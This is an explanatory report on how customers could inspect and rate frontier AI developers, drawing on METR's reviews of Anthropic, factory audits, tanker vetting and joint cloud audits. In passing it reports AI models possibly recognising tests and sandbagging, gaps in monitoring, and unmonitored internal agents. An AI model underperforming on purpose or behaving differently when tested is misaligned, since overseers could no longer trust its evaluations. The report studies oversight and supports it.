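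METR published its assessment of this argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

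The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what monitors miss would help people evade monitoring. Whatever the reason, a rater who saw only the public report would have rated the monitoring higher than one who saw the internal version. Even the reviewers had only Anthropic's own account, and without the logs they couldn't check how typical the examples were.

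How long a customer relies on a verdict should also depend on the reasons for it. If a developer's models are safe mostly because they can't yet do much harm, a more capable model could remove that protection. Anthropic's models are getting better quickly. From August to October, the company gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, although Brinsa notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

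With this access, METR could also check another part of the August report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference matters because developers tie precautions to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

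METR's access at Anthropic doesn't match any one assurance level. It had records and interviews of the kind AAL-2 requires, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. A rating should therefore state both the audit's nominal level and what the inspector saw.

### Secrecy and security objections

METR was given more access, but this did not give everyone else more evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details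 were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

The second reason is serious, because if rapid progress is dangerous, a public explanation of how to speed it up is dangerous too. But the company with the most to lose from the evidence decides what to remove. METR's terms reduced this problem. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The summer pilot at OpenAI had weaker terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

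Security is a separate objection, since an evaluator that holds developers' secrets becomes a target. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If 50 customers each kept a full inspection report, attackers would have 50 more targets.

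The evidence should mostly stay with the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under strict confidentiality, or having an AI system summarise what auditors can't see directly. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic now lets six METR employees work in its offices on company hardware, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. A rater can do without customer data and model architecture, but excluding privileged information could be more of a problem, because companies often have lawyers lead the investigation of a serious incident.

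A more basic objection is that even deep private access can't produce a reliable verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Auditors must therefore rely on judgement, which other researchers can't dispute or improve on if its grounds are secret. This objection seems right about whether a model is misaligned, but it applies much less to questions such as whether monitoring covered every internal agent or how many days a warning took to reach the head of security. A customer scheme would do well to base its ratings mainly on such facts and to present any overall verdict on misalignment as expert opinion.

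### Changing models, recognised tests and closed doors

An inspection's findings soon go out of date. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so a yearly visit could miss several generations. Even the pilot at OpenAI assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while the company was expanding it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if a condition fails. Software could monitor fast-changing features such as filters and tool permissions, while periodic inspections would cover slower-changing matters such as governance. A major release or incident would trigger a fresh review. This is sensible, but it relies on the developer to report changes or allow the monitoring,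 and the software would need to be secured.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may do so more consistently than researchers believe, and could underperform on purpose ("sandbag"). Testers could make tests more realistic, although a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. They could also compare test results with behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was for. Contrary to what one might expect, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use.

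That is encouraging for a rater, who needs to rank developers more than to know exact failure rates. But the ranking could still be wrong if one developer's models detect tests more often than another's. Customers can help by supplying records that inspectors lack, which show how agents behaved in their businesses on work that nobody had designed as a test.

Customers can usually examine only the products they buy. Anthropic used the unreleased models behind its acceleration every day, but no buyer could test them. Customers can instead rely on an inspector with more access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR has the highest tier,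 with employee-like access and similar publication rights. Customers could refuse to give credit for assessments that the developer had to approve before publication.

Raters also need similar access at every developer, or the most open company will look worst because they found more of its faults. This may be achievable, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

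### The minimum a customer scheme needs

A developer rating scheme could start well below AAL-3. Its inspector would need at least the following data and powers, which customers would have to secure in their contracts.

- A register of every model in use inside the company, with its permissions and the date staff first had access. It would have listed the internal model behind most of OpenAI's July break-ins.
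- The internal version of each risk report, marked to show what the company removed before publication. Without it, a rater would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring.
- The raw data behind a sample of the developer's claims, chosen by the inspector. This would catch errors like the miscounted survey answer, as well as selective reporting of good results.
- A log of incidents and near misses that records when each warning reached someone with authority. It would have shown that the May warning about OpenAI's message board had not reached the leaders who needed it.
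- Records of what the company's filters and monitors cover, including every lapse. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months, and the company has also disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among its failures.
- The power to test current models, including internal ones, on the developer's premises with safeguards off and reasoning visible. This would reveal a dangerous capability that filters hide from customers but a thief could use.
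- Private interviews with staff whom the inspector selects. METR has asked developers for private interviews, and they are the likeliest way to discover that people ignore a written procedure or are afraid to report a problem.
- Prompt notice of major changes, and the right to come back and check repairs. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw from the summer pilot that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.
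- The right to publish conclusions without the developer's approval, and to say which of them depend on redacted evidence. Otherwise a developer could suppress a bad finding, and buyers would take the silence for a clean result.

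## Who inspects, and who pays the inspector

An inspector with full access to a developer's records can still write a flattering report if the developer chooses and pays the inspector. The inspector wants to be hired again next year, and the developer can hire someone more lenient instead. This can happen without bribes, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients. An inspector who knows what result the client wants can also skip collecting the evidence and charge less. The best test of how to change these incentives comes from factories in western India.

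### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates from the regulator every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

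*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards achieved little. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Working with the regulator, the researchers tested a different arrangement for two years at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to it, and the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts.

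1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

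To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant *p*:

Δp = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings exactly would score 0. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams per litre, the repeat check found 200, and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant would be −0.6.

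Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at factories that still hired their own auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59 percent above it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of readings just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

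The new arrangement cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. Some firms audited factories in both groups, and they reported higher pollution at factories that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from selecting more honest auditors. Some misreporting continued. Of the particle readings, 39 percent still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

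Factories with assigned auditors also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty factories in the other group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings shrank the estimated effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These factories were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

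The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory if there were no repeat checks, and lenient auditors would still win clients without random assignment. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the checkers might collude with the auditors.

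### Which factory auditors find more violations

Like buyers of AI, brands that buy from foreign factories depend on reports about operations they can't easily see. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts this case and analyses nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

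Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between factories. For example, a supplier that pays for its own audit might be better run. A longer list of violations also isn't necessarily more accurate. The result on payment is still believable because it agrees with the experiment in Gujarat.

The result on returning inspectors is harder to apply to AI. Short and colleagues suggest that returning inspectors tend to look where they looked before and to see matters as the managers do. Yet Anthropic and its evaluators are moving towards long placements inside the company, for the good reason that a newcomer can spend weeks just learning which systems exist. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may suit complex work of this kind. A customer scheme could keep part of an inspection team each year, replace the rest, and have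 a different organisation repeat some of the work.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The one-page document sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then tests the same controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the repairs.

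Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no legal force. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings.

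The accord originally had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce its plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan points out that no date applies to the auditors' results. A developer could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that finishes in 2028.

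A larger gap, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a developer's controls, then test a narrow selection of them and issue a favourable report. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the criticism is correct. Under the accord, developers can choose their auditors and negotiate the scope and the fee, much as the factories in Gujarat did. Unlike the factories' auditors, these auditors aren't required to hold a licence that they could lose.

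Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If officials repeated a sample of each auditor's work, this would resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat. Until the government adds such a check, customers could ask each developer who its auditor is, what else that firm sells to the developer, and which risks the audit contract leaves out.

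### How the evaluators pay their way

The groups that know the most about testing frontier models are mostly small non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they lack a viable business model and that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

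METR says it accepts no money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates or from their staff, and it announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. The developers do give it access to their models and large amounts of free use for its tests. Hiring now limits METR more than money does. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

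Critics doubt that donations are enough to make evaluators independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In an open letter on how evaluators should work inside developers, the group said that developers should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman finds that the same people recur across the members' boards and staff, and that many of them have worked at AI companies. Much of the members' money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI's risks. Officials in the Trump administration have distrusted evaluators because of the same connection. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

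In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) raises the opposite worry, that METR is too friendly to the company it inspects. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

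These criticisms imply errors in different directions. An evaluator whose donors fear catastrophe might exaggerate the danger from every developer, while one with friends at Anthropic might go easier on that company than on its rivals. Friendship is the more serious problem for a rating, because equal severity towards all developers would leave their ranking unchanged. METR's published work, including its critical review of Anthropic's August risk report, doesn't look like the work of a captured inspector, though published criticism can't show what an evaluator decided not to pursue.

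Gyges's point about dismissal is the hardest to answer. In Gujarat, a factory with an assigned auditor could not dismiss the auditor to get a better report. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to inspect. A developer that can withdraw this permission has some of the power over its inspector that it would have if it paid the fee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inspector also depends on the employees who answer its questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

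Korbak says OpenAI gave no written reason and said only that the dismissal was about communication with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company explained in the exit call that it had lost trust because of too much talk with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denies it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three fired researchers had spoken publicly about AI's dangers. They believe the stated grounds were a pretext, and they wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

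OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement that appears in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

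The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, and the researchers say they were never given the details, so they can't rebut them. A company that lets inspectors in needs rules about what staff may hand over, and a serious violation could justify dismissal. But even if OpenAI acted fairly, its remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which would make private interviews less useful to a rater.

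A customer scheme could reduce this risk by having the developer list, in writing, the staff who may speak to the inspector and the subjects they may discuss. The developer could also promise that if it dismissed any of these people during an inspection or soon afterwards, it would tell the inspector why, in confidence. These rules would also protect the developer's secrets, since employees would know what they were allowed to discuss.

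### Verifiers with a state licence

Some reformers would let developers keep choosing their inspectors, but only from those the state approves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and in return certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. The oversight would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which is closer to what a customer rating needs than a test of one product.

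Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813. The bill would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom (2026) announced that the legislature had passed the bill on 30 August, but AI Frontiers says it failed this session. Connecticut has enacted a more cautious version as a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

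AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under these plans. A strict verifier could lose its clients to a more lenient one that holds the same licence. A liability shield would make the problem worse, because a developer would have more to gain from an easy certificate.

Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the alternatives are weaker, because legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and fixed rules would soon be out of date. They argue that competing private bodies could try different methods and update them quickly, while the government held them accountable for the results. Ball's plan also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

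Whether this reply works depends on the quality of the supervision. Gujarat's auditors held state certificates and risked losing them for false reports, yet they misreported on a large scale while the regulator gave their reports little more than a formal review. Competition may not help either, since Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors were laxer when they faced more of it. A licensing authority would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work and actually withdraw licences. Customers could reasonably treat a licence as evidence of competence, but they would still need to know who picked the verifier.

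### Four ways to pay

The state could also change who pays. AI Frontiers recommends mandatory liability insurance, under which an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money. Customers could pay for inspections themselves, or several parties could pay into a common fund that assigns the inspectors. The table compares these options with payment by the developer.

| Who pays | Independence | Access | Cost |
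|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, because it can hire someone more lenient next time | Easy to arrange, but the developer sets the limits | Falls on the developer, which has a reason to keep the inspection small |
| Buyers | Better, though buyers that rely on the developer may not welcome bad news | Depends on rights in their contracts | Modest if many share it, but some may leave others to pay |
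| Common fund | Strongest, if the fund assigns inspectors and checks their work | Depends on contracts or the developer's consent | Highest, because of repeat checks and administration |
| Insurer | Good for losses the policy covers, weak for other harm | Good if the developer can't operate without cover | Reaches the developer through its premium |

Credit ratings offer some further evidence for having buyers pay the inspector. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. But buyers also have conflicts of interest. A bank that has built its customer service on one developer's model may not want to learn that the developer is careless until it has a replacement.

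An insurer wants to learn about problems early, but only those that could cause losses it would have to pay for. If a policy covers up to £1 billion of damage, an accident that did £50 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than one that did £1 billion, so the insurer has no financial reason to check whether the larger accident is possible. It might also keep its findings to itself, and other customers would then see at most the premium.

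A common fund comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, and it need not be expensive. If it inspected six developers at $1 million each, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work for another $200,000 each, the total would be $7.2 million, or $144,000 for each of 50 large customers. Developers could contribute too, as long as their payments didn't depend on the findings and they had no say in who inspected them. But METR has a policy of refusing developers' money and might then be unable to take part, which is a reason to start with customers' money alone.

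Random assignment would be harder to copy. The experiment in Gujarat could draw on dozens of audit firms, but only a few organisations can currently inspect a frontier AI developer, and some of those would have to withdraw because of personal ties. The fund could begin by picking at random from a short list of qualified teams. Developers could object to a team with a proven conflict of interest, but not choose its replacement. The fund could also spend some of its money on training more inspectors for later years.

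## How buyers share inspections: oil tankers and cloud computing

Customers can split the cost of inspecting an AI developer only if each is willing to rely on other people's work. In a shared inspection, many buyers read the same report, and each decides for itself whether the supplier is acceptable. Oil companies have shared tanker inspections this way since 1993. European banks and insurers have audited cloud computing providers together since 2017.

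### A tanker inspection from request to report

An oil company that charters a tanker entrusts its cargo and reputation to a ship that someone else runs. Oil companies formed the industry's safety body, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), in 1970 after accidents such as the wreck of the Torrey Canyon. In 1993 OCIMF launched the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) to deal with sub-standard ships. SIRE 2.0, a rewritten version that inspectors complete on a tablet, replaced it in September 2024.

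Under OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Conditions of Participation, Policies and Procedures* (2023), a ship's operator requests an inspection and nominates one or more oil companies to commission it. If the first company declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the request passes to the next. The company that accepts chooses the inspector, and software checks the choice for conflicts of interest. The company should not send anyone with a conflicting tie to the operator. It should also avoid an inspector who has been aboard the same ship in the past 12 months, or who did more than a quarter of their inspections in the past year on that operator's ships.

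The operator and the oil company settle the cost between themselves. An operator that can choose which oil company to ask for an inspection has a little of the power that the factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. But the oil company picks the inspector, and because it may want to charter the ship, it has a reason to want an accurate report.

Before the visit, the operator uploads the ship's particulars, certificates, photographs and recent history, and declares that they are accurate. Software then compiles a list of questions for that ship from a common library of four kinds of questions.

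- Core questions cover the most serious risks, and the inspector asks them on every ship to which they apply. OCIMF ranked the risks with "bowtie" diagrams, which set out what could cause an accident, what could follow from it, and which safeguards stand in between.
- Rotational questions cover lesser risks. The software varies them unpredictably, so a crew has to be ready for all of them.
- Conditional questions check what the operator has declared. If it reports that specialists audited the ship, for instance, the inspector may have to see their report.
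- Campaign questions go into every inspection for a fixed period, in response to an incident or a trend in the industry.

The software doesn't use the ship's earlier inspection results, so a ship with a bad record doesn't get a harder list. The inspector does see the faults the previous inspector recorded under the core questions.

On board, the inspector examines the hull, machinery and equipment, and watches officers and crew do their normal work. The inspector asks crew members to explain or demonstrate duties that don't come up that day, such as using the lifeboats. The inspector records each fault, with evidence, as a "negative observation" about equipment, procedures or people. If a crew member does a task badly, the inspector also notes what may have contributed, such as fatigue or nervousness about the inspection. The tablet logs the time of every entry and counts the inspector's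 steps, which should make it harder to complete an inspection without walking around the ship.

Before leaving, the inspector goes through the negative observations with the ship's master, who can offer further evidence. A master who is unhappy with the inspection can end it early, but the inspector must then submit the unfinished report.

The company that commissioned the inspection reviews the draft. It can ask the inspector to correct a mistake but can't edit the text. The operator then has 14 days to attach comments before the report automatically enters the SIRE database. If the operator thinks the inspector made an error, it can ask the company to recall the draft, but the company can refuse. OCIMF or the company can later withdraw a report that proves biased or seriously wrong, but not just because the operator is unhappy with the result. OCIMF refunds everyone who bought a withdrawn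 report.

### Who reads the report, and why no ship passes or fails

The readers include OCIMF's members, terminal operators, port authorities and any company that regularly charters tankers. OCIMF lists reports at £47 each for full members and £58 for others. Public bodies that supervise ship safety pay nothing. Readers may not pass a report on. Each report stays available for 12 months.

According to OCIMF's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), the programme had 483 ship inspectors in 2025 and recorded 24,447 inspections of 10,039 ships. Readers bought 181,523 reports, more than seven for every inspection, and downloaded reports 188,034 times. Without shared reports, many of those buyers would have had to send their own inspector or charter the ship with less information.

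OCIMF leaves each reader of a SIRE report to decide whether it is acceptable under the reader's own criteria, instead of giving the ship a pass or a fail. This makes sense because buyers use ships differently. Several observations about mooring equipment might worry a company that plans to transfer oil between two ships at sea more than they would worry a company that will unload at a sheltered terminal. OCIMF also doesn't rank operators or publish statistics for comparing them, though a reader can buy many reports and do its own analysis. OCIMF encourages readers to look at the nature of the observations and not just count them.

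The arrangement has two drawbacks. It sets no common minimum standard, so one company may hire a ship that another turned down, even though both read the same report. Each company also needs staff who can interpret the reports. Large oil companies have vetting departments for this, but purchasing staff who can't interpret a model card would struggle with a report on an AI developer.

### Whether inspections prevent accidents

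OCIMF says it has no doubt that better-informed vetting has improved the quality of ships. In its *SIRE 2.0 Programme Survey 2024/25*, 82 percent of inspectors said the programme continuously improves safe operating standards. But OCIMF and its inspectors have an interest in believing that inspections work, and the best independent evidence concerns a different kind of inspection.

*Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) combined records of more than half a million ship arrivals with the insured value of the ships, their cargoes, and their liabilities for pollution and harm to third parties. It estimated how much an inspection saved by making costly incidents less likely. Across five types of ship, the average saving was between $70,000 and $190,000 per inspection, but the median was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of inspections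 accounted for much of the benefit. Inspections of older and larger ships saved more. *Quantification and Analysis of Risk Exposure in the Maritime Industry* (Knapp, 2021) later extended this kind of estimate to the world fleet.

The 2011 figures are for port state control, in which government inspectors board foreign ships in harbour. Unlike an oil company's inspectors, these inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and a government can ban it from its ports. Under the Paris MoU (2026), an agreement that coordinates such inspections mainly in Europe, the detention rate was 4.18 percent in 2025, and authorities banned 19 ships. An oil company can only decline to hire the ship. That may hurt the owner just as much, but we can't infer this from the estimate for state inspections.

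A second study came closer to separating the effects of state and industry inspections. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) examined over 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, along with data on accidents and both kinds of inspection. But they mainly asked how governments should choose which ships to inspect, and found that governments could improve safety considerably by giving more weight to each ship's risk of an accident. That finding doesn't establish how many accidents private vetting alone prevented.

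SIRE has probably prevented some accidents, since it gives buyers information they can act on and operators a commercial reason to fix faults, but nobody has shown how many. Tanker design was also changing as SIRE grew. A 1990 US law required new tankers to have double hulls, and international rules followed, so a modern tanker is less likely to spill oil when it runs aground, regardless of vetting. Operators that prepare carefully for vetting may also be the ones that would run safe ships anyway. To isolate the effect of vetting, researchers would need to compare similar ships with and without it, but they would struggle to find many unvetted tankers that do the same work.

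A rating based on inspection findings may not predict serious incidents well. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019) found very little correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. One possible explanation is that owners have to repair detained ships, which might prevent the accidents that the faults would have caused. Another is that inspectors find the faults that are easiest to see, while accidents have different causes. The paper recommends using both a ship's detention history and its incident history to predict future incidents. A rater of AI developers could likewise give near misses and actual incidents their own weight, and not assume that the developer with the longest list of faults is the most dangerous.

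*Econometric analysis of ship life cycles* (Bijwaard and Knapp, 2008) concluded that inspection regimes should put more emphasis on making sure that owners correct the deficiencies inspectors find.

### Repeated inspections

Sharing inspection reports was meant to spare crews from showing the same equipment to one oil company after another, but the average ship in SIRE still had 2.4 inspections in 2025, on top of any visits by government inspectors. In OCIMF's survey, 37 percent of companies that commission inspections agreed that SIRE reduces repeat inspections of the same ship, and 26 percent disagreed. Among companies that only read reports, 59 percent agreed. Compared with the previous survey, respondents felt that SIRE 2.0 leads to more repeat inspections than the old system did.

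The survey is weak evidence on this point. Few companies in either group responded, and the percentages for the readers are consistent with a sample of just 17. Ship operators, who have to host the inspections and have the most reason to complain, were not asked this question.

The main cause is probably that buyers disagree about how old a report may be. OCIMF keeps a report available for a year but lets buyers set a shorter limit, and a cautious buyer may want a report from the past six months. An operator that wants to work for the most cautious buyer has to meet that buyer's limit, even if every other customer would accept an older report.

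Operators can also cause repeat inspections. After a bad report, an operator might quickly ask for another inspection so that buyers see a better report first. OCIMF calls this a "covering inspection" and can withdraw the new report if the operator hasn't had time to make real changes. It also requires a valid reason for any inspection within 30 days of the last one. The Maritime Executive's *RightShip and NorthStandard Collaborate to Reduce Duplicate Inspections* reports that RightShip, which assesses ships for their customers, and the insurer NorthStandard have announced that they will work together to cut duplicate inspections.

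AI developers could soon have the same complaint. Several of them already host METR, must hire auditors under the White House accord, and will face audits under Illinois law from 2028. An inspection by customers would add to these unless the customers agreed on how recent an inspection must be and which parts of other inspectors' work they would accept.

### How banks audit cloud providers together

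A bank that keeps its records on a cloud provider's computers is still responsible for their security. Christina Hepp, an audit executive at Commerzbank, explains in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) that regulators treat the provider's controls as part of the bank's own and expect the bank to audit them. EU rules and the banks' contracts give banks the right to do this. But a provider with hundreds of banks as customers could hardly host a separate team of auditors from each.

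The banks responded by forming the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) in June 2017. *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) describes how it began from the viewpoint of Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company. The group tried out the method on Amazon's cloud business, AWS, later in 2017 and chose Microsoft's Azure for its first full audit in 2018. It had 39 members when it audited Google in 2020 and more than 50 by 2023.

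Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the saving with two banks. Suppose each audit takes 100 units of the provider's effort, of which 80 concern matters that both banks want to check and 20 are specific to one bank. Separate audits cost the provider 200 units. A joint audit costs it

80 + 20 + 20 = 120

The saving grows with the size of the group. If the same split held for 50 banks, separate audits would take 5,000 units of the provider's effort and a joint one would take 80 + (50 × 20) = 1,080. Each bank would account for its own 20 units and a small share of the common 80. Real savings would be smaller because 50 banks would need many meetings to reach agreement.

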